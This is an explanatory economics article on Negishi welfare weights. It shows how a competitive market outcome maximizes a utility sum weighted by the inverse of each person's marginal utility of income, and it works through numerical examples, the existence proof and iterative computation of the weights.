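# Negishi Welfare Weights and AI Objectives That Replicate Market Outcomes

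## Utility, markets and weighted sums

Welfare weights are the numbers by which a planner multiplies each person's utility before adding the results. A government planning a road needs such weights, as does a computer model that searches for the best path of carbon emissions or an AI that acts for a thousand people whose wishes conflict. Utilitarians weight everyone's utility equally. An economist can instead derive the weights from the market, by working out which ones would have led a planner to choose exactly the outcome that people reach by buying and selling.

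Those weights are named after the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), he showed that a competitive market outcome maximizes a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is the inverse of the utility they would get from one more unit of money. Climate-economics models have used such weights for decades. If money does less for people who already have plenty of it, copying the market gives the greatest weight to the desires of those with the least need for goods and services, as the think tank Equitable Growth pointed out in *Must-Read*, a short notice of the 1960 paper.

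### The basic concepts

Utility is a number for how well a person likes what they have. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, define it by preference alone, so one basket of goods gets at least as high a number as another exactly when the person likes it at least as well. If Ann would rather have tea than coffee, tea gets the higher number. She orders the same drink whether the numbers are 2 and 1 or 200 and 1.

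Diminishing marginal utility means that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. A hungry person gets more from the first loaf of bread in a day than from the fifth, which goes stale. The marginal utility of income is the extra utility a person gets from one more unit of money to spend, and it also falls as income rises. An extra dollar buys dinner for someone who lives on two dollars a day, but a surgeon would hardly notice it. Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians judged policies by total happiness, and HET Website's *The Paretian System* recounts the case for redistribution that grew out of this view. On that argument, moving a dollar from a rich person to a poor one raises total happiness because the dollar is worth more to the poor person.

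A person's endowment is what they own before trade, including goods, capital and labour. A baker's endowment might be an oven, a sack of flour and ten hours of work a day. Arrow and Debreu also count shares in the profits of firms. Once there are prices, the endowment determines the person's budget.

A competitive equilibrium consists of prices and purchases at which everyone buys what they like best within their budget and all markets clear. If one fish trades for two loaves, and at that price the fishers want to sell thirty fish and the bakers want to buy thirty, the fish market clears. "Competitive" means that everyone takes prices as given, because nobody is large enough to move them. Arrow and Debreu proved that such prices exist under fairly general conditions. One condition that matters a good deal for questions of fairness is that each person must own something, or be able to do some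 kind of work, that has a positive price.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If Ann likes tea but holds coffee, and Ben likes coffee but holds tea, their situation is inefficient because both would gain from a swap. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, treats efficiency as necessary but far from sufficient for an acceptable outcome. He gives the example of a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps a group of slaves alive. This arrangement is efficient as long as the dictator cannot gain any more and no slave can gain without a loss to someone else. Mass starvation can also be efficient, if relieving it would make any of the survivors worse off.

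### The two welfare theorems

The first welfare theorem states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu each found the modern proof in 1951, and Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, calls this proof the most important argument in neoclassical economics. Suppose that some other outcome would make everybody better off. Each person's basket in that outcome must cost more, at market prices, than the person's income, since otherwise they would have bought it. The total cost of these baskets therefore exceeds the income of the whole economy, so the economy cannot deliver that outcome.

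For full efficiency, the argument's only assumption about people's tastes is local non-satiation, which means that whatever a person has, some small change would please them more. Its much stronger assumption is that there is a market for everything people care about. A factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing, but no one buys or sells the smoke, so the price of the factory's goods leaves out the damage. Geanakoplos explains that Arrow described such side effects as missing markets. Missing insurance has a similar effect. If people cannot trade against every risk they face, the equilibrium is generally inefficient.

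Conversely, under the second welfare theorem, markets can reach any Pareto efficient outcome if suitable transfers are made first. A transfer is a payment from one person or region to another with nothing given in return. The transfers must be lump-sum, meaning that their size does not depend on what a person does, so nobody can change theirs by working or buying less. An income tax is not lump-sum because it depends on how much a person earns.

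The second welfare theorem has stricter conditions than the first, and the central one is convexity. For consumers, convexity means that someone who likes two baskets equally well must like a mixture of them at least as well. This is plausible for bread and fish, but less so for half a house in the city and half a house in the country. For production, convexity rules out economies of scale. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) notes that the first theorem requires only that the marginal utility of income be positive, while the second depends on convexity. Hammond adds that preferences must be continuous, and that the target allocation must not be so unequal that a small group already has everything it could use.

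The theorem depends on these transfers. Hammond points out that with ownership fixed, there are typically only a handful of equilibria, whereas the efficient outcomes form a continuum, which is a curve for two people and a surface with n − 1 dimensions for n people. A market that starts from the existing pattern of ownership will therefore almost never reach the particular efficient outcome a planner wants. Even the right transfers do not guarantee that outcome, since the economy may settle in a second, much worse equilibrium.

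Competition makes a market outcome efficient, and people's endowments, meaning what they own before trading, largely determine which efficient outcome the market reaches. If the same people with the same tastes had started with different endowments, trade would have led them to a different but equally efficient outcome.

### Weights and the efficient frontier

A planner with welfare weights also reaches an efficient outcome, but by a different method. Suppose the planner has 100 loaves to divide between two people, Ann and Ben. Each person's utility is the square root of the number of loaves they eat, so 25 loaves give a utility of 5 and 100 loaves give 10. Each extra loaf adds less utility than the one before, which is called diminishing marginal utility.

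A graph can show Ann's utility along the bottom and Ben's up the side. The squares of the two utilities add up to 100 whenever Ann and Ben eat all the bread, so the divisions without waste form a quarter circle with a radius of 10, called the efficient frontier. Ann has all the bread at the right-hand end of the curve, and Ben has it all at the top. Points inside the curve leave bread uneaten, and points outside it would take more than 100 loaves.

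The planner maximizes $w_A u_A + w_B u_B$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two utilities and $w_A$ and $w_B$ the welfare weights. All the points that give the same total lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets how steep the line is. The planner pushes the line outward, keeping its slope, until it only just touches the quarter circle. The point of contact is the planner's choice:

| Weight on Ann : weight on Ben | Ann's loaves | Ben's loaves |
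|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 : 1 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 : 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 : 3 | 10 | 90 |

In the row where Ann has 90 loaves, one more loaf would add about three times as much to Ben's utility as to Ann's, but the planner multiplies Ann's gain by three, so moving a loaf in either direction would not increase the weighted sum. Reading the table from right to left gives the weights implied by a division. If a planner chose to give Ann 90 loaves and Ben 10, anyone who knows the two utility functions can infer that the planner weighted Ann's utility three times as heavily as Ben's.

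Every row of the table is efficient, so efficiency is no reason to choose one row's weights over another's.

The match between weights and efficient outcomes is close but not perfect, and *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows exactly where it fails. The paper assumes that the set of achievable utilities is convex, meaning that its frontier has no dents. (A straight line pushed in from outside would never touch the points at the bottom of a dent.) Under that assumption, every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum with no negative weights, and maximizing any sum whose weights are all positive leads to an efficient outcome.

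Weights of zero break the match between efficient outcomes and weighted sums. Giving Ann all 100 loaves is efficient, but no positive weight on Ben leads there, because the first crumbs would do Ben so much good that the planner would always give him a few. A planner who gives Ben a weight of zero, however, may waste bread. If Ann is full after 64 loaves, this planner has no reason to prefer giving Ben the other 36 over letting them rot, although only giving them to Ben is efficient. Che and colleagues restore the match by adding rounds. The planner takes the outcomes that tie in one round and maximizes again among them with new weights, and in the last round everyone's weight is positive.

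The best-known argument for adding utilities, rather than combining them with another formula, comes from the economist John Harsanyi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* summarizes his 1955 theorem: if a planner faces risky choices, maximizes expected social welfare and respects people's own preferences about the risks, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Critics object that such a planner sees no benefit in a fair lottery. If giving a prize to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, then tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann. Even for those who accept it, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, which have to come from elsewhere.

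### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The bread example assumed that a unit of Ann's utility is the same size as a unit of Ben's. Nothing Ann or Ben does could confirm this.

People's choices reveal a good deal about each of them separately. Purchases show how a person ranks things, and choices among gambles also show the size of the person's gains, as Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. If Ben would rather have bread for certain than toss a coin for cake or nothing, then the step from nothing to bread is worth more to him than the step from bread to cake. Enough choices of this kind determine Ben's utility function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales.

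The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states that replacing a person's utility function $W_i$ with $a_i W_i + b_i$, where $a_i$ is any positive number, preserves the information it contains. Each person can have a different $a_i$, so there is no common scale.

This freedom causes no problem until someone adds different people's utilities. If we triple all of Ben's utility numbers, he makes the same purchases and accepts the same gambles, but a planner with equal weights now gives him 90 loaves instead of 50. The rule "count everyone equally" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units of utility, and neither does a welfare weight of 3. Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, saw this problem early. Binmore (2009) takes the epigraph of *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* from a passage in which Bentham remarks that "you might as well pretend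 to add 20 apples to 20 pears."

Harsanyi rejects the view, held by many economists, that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless because each of us has direct access to only one mind. Someone who asks which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket is already comparing utility gains between people. A utilitarian sum needs only this kind of comparison, not a comparison of how happy people are to begin with. In Harsanyi's account, people differ in what they get out of things because of their genes, education and experience, and one set of psychological laws links those causes to everyone's utility. We know these laws badly and will often misjudge people whose background is far from our own, but that does not make the comparisons meaningless. Harsanyi concedes that some cases are hard. For example, an outsider may be unable to tell whether admirers of a very esoteric kind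 of abstract art enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

Others have looked for a natural unit. The essay *Welfare Economics*, on the website utilitarianism.net, discusses the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's proposal to measure happiness in the smallest increments a person can perceive. Another method rescales each person's utility to run from the worst outcome for that person to the best. This produces a common unit, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that it is far from obvious that a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar should count as equally well off when each gets their wish.

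Harsanyi seems right about bread, pain and most of what public policy deals with, where people's reactions are alike enough for rough comparisons to be better than none. But choices alone still do not supply a common unit, so anyone who adds utilities has to bring in a psychological assumption or a moral judgement. Lionel Robbins, the economist whose 1932 book did most to drive such comparisons out of economics, later came close to this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained in 1981 that he had meant to make clear that the comparisons are normative, and that they remain useful and necessary.

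Almost every policy hurts somebody, so a planner who avoids comparing people's utility by approving only changes that harm no one will approve very little. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to solve this problem with compensation tests. In Kaldor's version, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers out of their gains, whether or not they actually do. The test doesn't refer to utility, but it measures gains and losses by what people would pay, and rich people can pay more for what they want. Changes that benefit them therefore pass easily, and they need not pay the losers anything.

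## How a market outcome maximizes a weighted sum

A competitive equilibrium is efficient, and if the efficient frontier does not curve inward, every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. So there are weights that would lead a planner to choose the market outcome. Negishi found a formula for them in 1960, largely as a by-product of a new proof that a competitive equilibrium exists.

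Economists long took the existence of a market equilibrium for granted. Léon Walras, who founded general equilibrium theory in 1874, only counted his equations and unknowns, according to HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium*. But a system can have as many equations as unknowns and still have no solution, or only one with a negative price. Abraham Wald gave a proof for a rather inflexible model in 1936. In 1954, Arrow and Debreu published their general proof, and Lionel McKenzie proved existence in a model of international trade. These later proofs establish that there are prices at which demand for each good does not exceed supply, whereas Negishi looked for welfare weights.

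### A market with two people

Suppose that Ana and Ben trade two goods, x and y. Their utilities are

$$u_A = 0.75\log x_A + 0.25\log y_A, \qquad u_B = 0.25\log x_B + 0.75\log y_B,$$

so both of them like both goods, but Ana cares more about x and Ben more about y. Ana owns 55 units of x and 25 of y. Ben owns 10 of each. (Two people would haggle, so it may help to imagine a thousand Anas and a thousand Bens.)

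When utility is logarithmic, the marginal utility of a good is its coefficient divided by its quantity. If Ana has 60 units of x, one more adds about 0.75/60, or 0.0125, to her utility. People with such utilities spend a fixed share of their wealth on each good, whatever the prices. Ana spends three quarters of hers on x and one quarter on y, while Ben spends one quarter on x and three quarters on y.

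If both prices are one dollar, Ana's endowment is worth 80 dollars and Ben's is worth 20. Ana wants 60 units of x and 20 of y, and Ben wants 5 of x and 15 of y. Together they want 65 of x and 35 of y, which is what they own between them, so these prices clear both markets. Ana gives Ben 5 units of y for 5 units of x, after which neither wants to trade further.

### The planner's prices

A planner now divides the same 65 units of x and 35 of y without a market. The planner maximizes $w_A u_A + w_B u_B$, where the two welfare weights add up to one, and ignores who owned what.

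Under the best division, moving a little x from one person to the other cannot raise the weighted sum. Ana's marginal utility of x times her weight must therefore equal Ben's marginal utility of x times his:

$$w_A\,\frac{0.75}{x_A} = w_B\,\frac{0.25}{x_B}.$$

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the planner divides x between Ana and Ben in the ratio 0.6 to 0.05, or 12 to 1, so Ana gets 60 units and Ben gets 5. The same calculation for y gives a ratio of 0.2 to 0.15, so Ana gets 20 units and Ben gets 15. This allocation is the market outcome. With equal weights, the planner gives Ana three quarters of the x and one quarter of the y, and Ben the rest.

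| | Ana's x and y | Ben's x and y |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 55 and 25 | 10 and 10 |
| Market outcome | 60 and 20 | 5 and 15 |
| Planner with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 60 and 20 | 5 and 15 |
| Planner with equal weights | 48.75 and 8.75 | 16.25 and 26.25 |

Moving from the market outcome to the outcome in the last row would lower Ana's utility by 0.36 and raise Ben's by 0.71. A planner who weights them equally would make the move. A planner who gives Ana a weight of 0.8 and Ben a weight of 0.2 would count Ana's loss as 0.29 and Ben's gain as 0.14, and so would keep the market outcome.

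Each good in the planner's problem also has a shadow price, which is the amount the weighted sum would rise if there were one more unit of the good to hand out. The shadow price of x is the quantity on either side of the equation above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the shadow prices of x and y are both 0.01, while their market prices were both 1. The ratio is the same in both cases, and only the ratio matters, because multiplying every price by a hundred also multiplies everyone's wealth by a hundred and leaves their choices unchanged.

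Negishi proved that shadow prices have nearly all the properties of market prices, for any number of consumers, goods and firms and for any weights. His planner decides what each firm produces as well as who consumes what. If some of a good is left over, its shadow price is zero, since one more unit would add nothing to the weighted sum. Each firm also makes as much profit as it can at these prices. If a mill could raise its profit by grinding more wheat, the extra flour would add more to the weighted sum than the lost wheat would take away, so the planner's choice would not have maximized the sum.

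Consumers are also nearly in equilibrium. At the shadow prices, none of them could buy a basket they like better for the same money. But a consumer's basket may cost more or less than their endowment is worth. The planner's problem has no individual budget constraints, so for most weights consumers' budgets don't balance.

The argument rests on assumptions about tastes, technology and ownership. Utility must be continuous, increasing and concave, where concave means that marginal utility never rises as consumption grows. Many utility functions describe the same ranking of baskets, and Negishi needs only one of them to be concave. Firms must have non-increasing returns, so that doubling all inputs never more than doubles output. Suppose instead that a water company has an expensive pipe and almost no cost per litre. The planner would want plenty of water, at a shadow price close to the cost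 of one more litre. At that price the company could never pay for the pipe, so it would close rather than supply what the planner wants. *Yquilibrium* (2023), which develops a theory for economies without convexity, identifies this as the limit of Negishi's method, which needs a convex set of achievable utilities.

The other conditions on firms are mild. Firms can stay idle, cannot run production backwards, and cannot make something out of nothing. HET Website lists the last condition as "no land of Cockaigne", after the mythical country of plenty. Every consumer also starts with a positive endowment, which guarantees the positive income that the proof needs at its last step.

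### The formula for the weights

The planner and the consumer solve different problems, and the weights come from comparing the two solutions. Write $x_{ij}$ for person $i$'s consumption of good $j$, and $p_j$ for the good's price. The planner gives person $i$ more of good $j$ until the weighted gain has fallen to the shadow price:

$$w_i\,\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_{ij}} = p_j.$$

A consumer in a market has a budget. A sensible shopper spends so that the last dollar adds the same utility on every good, since otherwise it would pay to buy less of one good and more of another. That amount is the person's marginal utility of income, $\lambda_i$. One dollar buys $1/p_j$ units of good $j$, so

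$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_{ij}} = \lambda_i\, p_j.$$

If the planner's choice is to be the market outcome, both equations must hold for the same basket and the same prices. Putting the consumer's equation into the planner's gives $w_i \lambda_i p_j = p_j$, and therefore

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}.$$

A Negishi weight is the inverse of a person's marginal utility of income at the market outcome. The two equations are exact only for goods the person consumes. If someone hates fish and buys none, we know only that the first fish would be worth less to them than its price. Negishi covers such cases with inequalities, and one good that the person does buy is enough to determine the weight.

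For Ana, the last dollar spent on x adds 0.75/60 to her utility and the last dollar spent on y adds 0.25/20. Both equal 1/80. For Ben, the figures are 0.25/5 and 0.75/15, which both equal 1/20. The inverses are 80 and 20. Dividing them by 100 so that they sum to one gives weights of 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben.

The weights here are proportional to wealth because the consumers have logarithmic utility. *The Economy's Potential* works through a very similar example, in which two consumers have three units of each good between them, and finds that each consumer's weight is their share of total income. With other utility functions, the weights need not be proportional to wealth.

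A person's money weight is their welfare weight multiplied by their marginal utility of income. It is the value the planner places on giving that person one extra dollar. The money weight is 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.01 for Ana and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for Ben. Negishi weights always make money weights equal across people, because $w_i \lambda_i = 1$ for everyone before any rescaling. The planner therefore does not care who gets the next dollar and has no reason to change the market outcome.

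The formula also keeps the planner's allocation from depending on the units in which each person's utility is measured. If we triple all of Ben's utility numbers, his marginal utility of income triples too, his Negishi weight falls to a third of what it was, and the planner still gives him 5 units of x and 15 of y. A planner who wants to copy the market therefore never has to decide whether Ana's unit of utility is as big as Ben's. With equal weights, tripling Ben's numbers could change the allocation.

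### Weights that balance every budget

The formula alone does not give us the weights. We need the equilibrium prices to calculate Ana's marginal utility of income, but we need the weights to get those prices from the planner's problem. We still have to show that some set of weights satisfies the formula at the prices it produces.

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only two people. If Ana's weight is close to zero, the planner gives her next to nothing, so her basket costs much less than her endowment is worth. If her weight is close to one, she gets nearly everything, which costs more than her endowment is worth because some of it belonged to Ben. As her weight rises from zero to one, the value of her endowment minus the cost of her basket changes continuously from positive to negative, so it must be zero at some weight. At that weight Ana's budget balances, and so does Ben's, because the two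 baskets together use up exactly what the two own.

With more people there are many differences to bring to zero at once, so Negishi used a fixed-point theorem. A fixed point of a rule is something the rule leaves unchanged. Brouwer's theorem, the oldest of this kind, implies that if someone spreads a map of a park on the ground inside the park, some point on the map lies exactly above the place it stands for. Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem in 1941 to rules that may return several answers. Negishi needed the extension because a planner can be indifferent between several allocations. For instance, if Ana and Ben both regarded tea and coffee as perfect substitutes, the planner would not mind who got which.

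The rule in the proof starts from any list of weights, baskets, production plans and prices, and returns a new list. The new baskets, plans and prices are the planner's solution for the old weights. The new weights come from the old budgets. For each person, take the income $M_i$, including any share in firms' profits, and subtract the cost $C_i$ of the person's basket. Divide the difference by a large constant $A$, add the result to the old weight, and replace anything negative with zero:

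$$w_i' = \max\left(0,\; w_i + \frac{M_i - C_i}{A}\right).$$

The next step is to rescale the new weights so that they add up to one. People with money left over get a higher weight, and people who have overspent get a lower one.

By Kakutani's theorem this rule has a fixed point, and at a fixed point every budget balances. The argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody's weight is zero. A person with a weight of zero would have a basket that costs nothing, and since everybody has a positive income, the rule would raise that weight, so the list would not be a fixed point.
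2. The weights do not change, so the rescaling must exactly undo the adjustment. It multiplies all weights by the same factor. That is possible only if everybody has money left over, everybody has overspent, or everybody's budget balances.
3. The planner's baskets together cost exactly as much as everybody's income together, so it cannot be that everybody has money left over or that everybody has overspent.

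Markets clear and firms maximize profit because the allocation is a planner's optimum. Each consumer has the best basket they can afford because it costs exactly what they have to spend. These are all the conditions for an equilibrium, so an equilibrium exists.

*The Economy's Potential* reaches the same conclusion with the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, a result about fields of arrows, under the stronger assumption that utilities are strictly concave. The proof extends the two-person argument to more people. At every list of weights, an arrow shows how unbalanced budgets would push the weights. Near the edge, where somebody's weight is close to zero, the arrows point inward because that person is spending almost nothing. A smooth field of arrows that points inward all along the edge must have an arrow of zero length somewhere in the interior, and all budgets balance at that point.

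### Finding the weights by iteration

Rolf Mantel, an Argentine economist who wrote a dissertation at Yale in the 1960s on computing equilibria, complained that Kakutani's theorem guarantees a solution but does not show how to find it. *Rolf Mantel and the Computability of General Equilibria* (Tohmé, 2006) reports that this led him to look for a proof of existence that would also calculate the equilibrium.

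The rule from Negishi's proof suggests a procedure, though:

1. Guess the weights.
2. Solve the planner's problem, which gives baskets and shadow prices.
3. At those prices, compare what each person's basket costs with what their endowment is worth.
4. Raise the weights of those who spend less than they own, lower the weights of those who spend more, and go back to the second step.

For Ana and Ben, the adjustment can be simple. Because their utilities are logarithmic, each person's weight equals their share of total spending, so a person with a weight of 0.8 gets a basket that costs 80% of the value of all goods. The natural next guess for Ana's weight is therefore the share of that value she owns. (Negishi's adjustment is exactly this if the goods are worth 1 in total and $A$ is 1.) The table starts from equal weights and scales prices so that all goods together are worth 100 dollars.

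| Ana's weight | Price of x | Price of y | Ana's basket | Cost of her basket | Value of her endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.77 | 1.43 | 48.75 x, 8.75 y | 50.0 | 78.0 |
| 0.780 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 59.4 x, 19.0 y | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| 0.799 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60.0 x, 19.9 y | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| 0.800 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60.0 x, 20.0 y | 80.0 | 80.0 |

In the first round, y is more expensive than x because Ben, who likes y, has a larger weight than he will in the end, and because there is less y than x. Even at these prices, Ana's endowment is worth 78 dollars and her basket only 50, so her weight rises to 0.780. The weights converge to three decimal places after three rounds of adjustment.

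It goes this fast because Ana's share of the endowments hardly depends on her weight. If her current weight is $w$, her next one is

$$w' = 0.7473 + 0.0659\,w.$$

Each round cuts the remaining error to about a fifteenth of its previous size, and only a weight of 0.8 stays the same from one round to the next. The starting guess makes almost no difference. If we start by giving Ana a weight of zero, her next weight is 0.747.

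The first row of the table describes the outcome with equal weights. For the market to reach that outcome, Ana would have to give Ben the difference of 28 dollars. She would then have 50 dollars to spend, and at those prices she would choose exactly the planner's basket. Any set of positive weights describes a market equilibrium with transfers in this way, and Negishi weights are the ones for which the transfers are all zero.

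In other economies, finding the weights can be harder. When marginal utility falls slowly, a slightly higher weight moves many goods, so a correction that looks reasonable may overshoot, and the next may overshoot in the other direction. Smaller steps help but do not fully solve the problem. Mantel (1999), in *El proceso de ajuste del bienestar*, studied a process that adjusts weights by the difference between income and spending, and found that it is not always stable. Adjusting prices by the difference between demand and supply can also fail, but in a different set of economies. If an economy has several equilibria, more than one set of weights will balance the budgets.

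### Why economists compute with weights

The main reason to find a market outcome through an imaginary planner is that most models have far fewer consumers than goods. Only relative weights matter, so an economy with three consumers has two unknown weights, however many goods it contains. The same economy can easily have hundreds of unknown prices, particularly because economists treat bread today and bread in ten years as different goods. *The Economy's Potential* makes this point about equations, since the planner approach has one balanced-budget equation for each consumer, while the usual approach has one equation for each good.

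Solving the planner's problem for given weights is also comparatively easy, because it means maximizing a concave function over a convex set, which computers do reliably even with very many variables. The hard part, in which everything depends on everything else, is reduced to finding a short list of weights.

Kübler (2026) uses the method this way in *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold*. One of the paper's models has four kinds of household, a climate that warms with emissions, and a price for consumption in every period. The unknowns are the households' weights and total consumption in the first period, and from these the computer works forward to capital, prices, emissions and each household's consumption. Firms in the model cause damage that they do not pay for, so the market outcome is not efficient and no planner would choose it as a whole. The weights can still be used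 because they only have to describe how the households divide the available consumption. Kübler finds that the approach is often computationally more efficient than working with prices, even when the welfare theorems fail.

Computed solutions are never exact, and the kind of error depends on what the program searches over. If it searches over prices and stops early, demand does not quite equal supply, and people in the model consume goods that nobody has made. If it searches over weights instead, stopping early still leaves every market cleared, but some budgets are slightly out of balance. Kübler reads these budget errors as small transfers between households. The program subtracts the sum of the squared budget gaps from its objective as a penalty. As the weight on the penalty increases, the transfers shrink towards zero and the solution approaches a true equilibrium.

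No search for the weights is necessary if people come to the market with fixed sums of money instead of goods, because their budgets then don't depend on prices. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published a problem of this kind in 1959, a year before Negishi's paper, and *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) sets it out. A planner multiplies the logarithm of each person's utility by that person's budget and maximizes the sum. Ana's and Ben's utilities are already logarithms of a suitable kind, so if Ana came with 80 dollars and Ben with 20, the planner could use 80 and 20 as weights and reach the market outcome immediately. In our example, Ana brings goods whose value depends on prices, so it took a few rounds to find that they were worth 80 dollars.

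Economists noticed these advantages early. Young (2008), in *Negishi's contributions to the development of economic analysis*, describes research programmes that grew out of Negishi's work, among them computable general equilibrium, the branch of economics that builds numerical models of whole economies. Negishi (2008), in *Unnoticed predecessors of the early Negishi theorems*, observed that economists now use the method intensively to prove that equilibria exist and to calculate them. He also found a forerunner in Johann Heinrich von Thünen, a German economist who died in 1850, and interpreted his odd theory of the natural wage as a first attempt at the same idea. Climate economists were drawn to the method for much the same reason. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) explains that a weighted sum is a computationally convenient way to find the competitive equilibrium between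 regions.

### Endowments in, weights out

The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are calculated from tastes and endowments, so they change if the endowments change. If Ana and Ben swapped endowments and kept their tastes, Ana's weight would fall from 0.8 to about 0.24. If each owned half of all the x and half of all the y, the Negishi weights would be equal, and the market itself would lead to the outcome in which Ana has 48.75 units of x and Ben has 16.25.

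The weights depend on the value of each person's endowment, not on which goods it contains. Suppose Ana owned 45 units of x and all 35 units of y, and Ben owned the other 20 units of x. At prices of one dollar, their wealth would still be 80 and 20, so they would want the same baskets as before and the weights would still be 0.8 and 0.2.

Ana's weight would be just as large without trade. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) show this in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* with a one-good economy. If Ana owns 80 loaves and Ben owns 20, there is nothing to swap them for, so no trade takes place. The outcome still maximizes a weighted sum, and with logarithmic utility the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2. In their view, the inequality comes from the initial endowments, and the market just leaves it in place.

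In his 1960 paper, Negishi emphasizes the "welfare aspect" of equilibrium, by which he means the mathematical fact that an equilibrium maximizes some suitably defined sum. He does not defend the endowments or say that a planner ought to use these weights. Argenziano and Gilboa likewise regard the weights as a tool that Negishi needed for the proof, and point out that many later economists have used the technique without making any claim about what is good. The separate question of whether the weights also have a moral meaning arises once someone uses them to choose a policy.

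A government can use Negishi weights to predict a market outcome without believing that people should count in those proportions. In one of Kübler's examples, a government takes part of everyone's endowment of one good and turns it into a public good that benefits everybody. The government has its own welfare weights, which express how much it cares about each person. It uses the Negishi weights in the same calculation, but only to work out what people will consume once they have traded what is left. A government that cared mostly about Ben would still have to give Ana the larger Negishi weight whenever she was richer, or it would predict the market outcome wrongly.

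## Why the weights rise with wealth

Ana's Negishi weight was four times Ben's because she was four times as wealthy and both had logarithmic utility. With another utility function, her weight could have been 2 or 16 times his for the same gap in wealth. The ratio depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people consume more.

Economists usually describe this speed with a single number, the elasticity of marginal utility, written η (the Greek letter eta). When a person's consumption rises by one percent, their marginal utility falls by about η percent. The standard utility function with a constant η is

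$$u(c) = \frac{c^{\,1-\eta}}{1-\eta},$$

where $c$ is the number of dollars a person spends. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and logarithmic utility takes its place. In every case the marginal utility of a dollar is $c^{-\eta}$. A Negishi weight is the inverse of that, so if everyone has the same utility function,

$$w = c^{\,\eta}.$$

| How much more the richer person consumes | Weight ratio at η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
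|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 times | 1 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 100 times | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The square-root utility in the bread example has an η of 0.5, so a planner who gave Ana nine times as much bread as Ben must have weighted her utility only three times as heavily as Ben's.

A higher η increases the weights of the rich because it means an extra dollar does less for them relative to the poor, and the weights have to offset that difference. If a dollar does a hundred times as much for a poor person as for a rich one, a planner will leave it with the rich person only if the rich person's utility counts a hundred times as much. Utilitarians cite the same difference as a reason to redistribute, so the stronger their case is, the more unequal the weights must be to reproduce an outcome without redistribution.

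The economist Brad DeLong derives the same inverse rule in *The Market's Social Welfare Function* (2003) by considering a tiny transfer between two people. The title is his name for the weighted sum.

In Equitable Growth's *A Non-Sokratic Dialogue on Social Welfare Functions* (2003), DeLong has two professors calculate the weights for η = 2. Bill Gates gets about 400 million times the weight of one of the professors, who gets about 40,000 times the weight of an average Bengali peasant. Gates's weight is therefore about 16 trillion times the peasant's. Weights rise with the square of wealth when η = 2, so these figures imply that Gates was about four million times as rich as the peasant. With logarithmic utility, the ratio of their weights would also be about four million, so choosing η = 2 multiplies it by another four million.

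### Adding up dollars

A planner with Negishi weights does not need to know η to judge a small change. Money weights are equal whatever η is, so the change in the weighted sum is just the total change in dollars:

$$\Delta W \approx \sum_i w_i\,u'(c_i)\,\Delta c_i = \sum_i \Delta c_i.$$

The same holds for non-monetary benefits. A person's willingness to pay for a small benefit is the utility it adds divided by their marginal utility of income, which equals the utility gain multiplied by their Negishi weight. Suppose a visit to the doctor would add 0.05 to the utility of either Ana, whose wealth is $80, or Ben, whose wealth is $20. With logarithmic utility, Ana would pay about $4 for the visit and Ben about $1. The planner therefore sends the doctor to Ana, even though the visit would benefit Ben just as much.

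Now suppose that a project would give Ana 3 dollars and cost Ben 2.

| | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in dollars | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Change in utility, equal weights | +0.04 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Change in utility, Negishi weights of 80 and 20 | +2.95 | −2.11 | +0.84 |

The project passes with Negishi weights but fails with equal weights. A dollar is worth about four times as much to Ben as to Ana, so a planner with equal weights would approve the project only if Ana gained at least 8.90 dollars.

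Ana could pay Ben $2.50 out of her gain, which would leave each of them 50 cents better off. Every planner with positive weights would approve of the project with that payment. They disagree only if she keeps the money. Because she *could* pay him, the project passes the Kaldor-Hicks compensation test, the usual basis of cost-benefit analysis.

Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, prove that this test and Negishi weighting are equivalent. They start with a policy's effect on each person's utility, which is the change in consumption times marginal utility. Weighting this by the inverse of marginal utility leaves only the change in consumption. They then add up many such small changes by integration and find that the weighted sum is everyone's consumption in dollars, discounted for time. This sum rises exactly when the winners gain more dollars than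 the losers lose.

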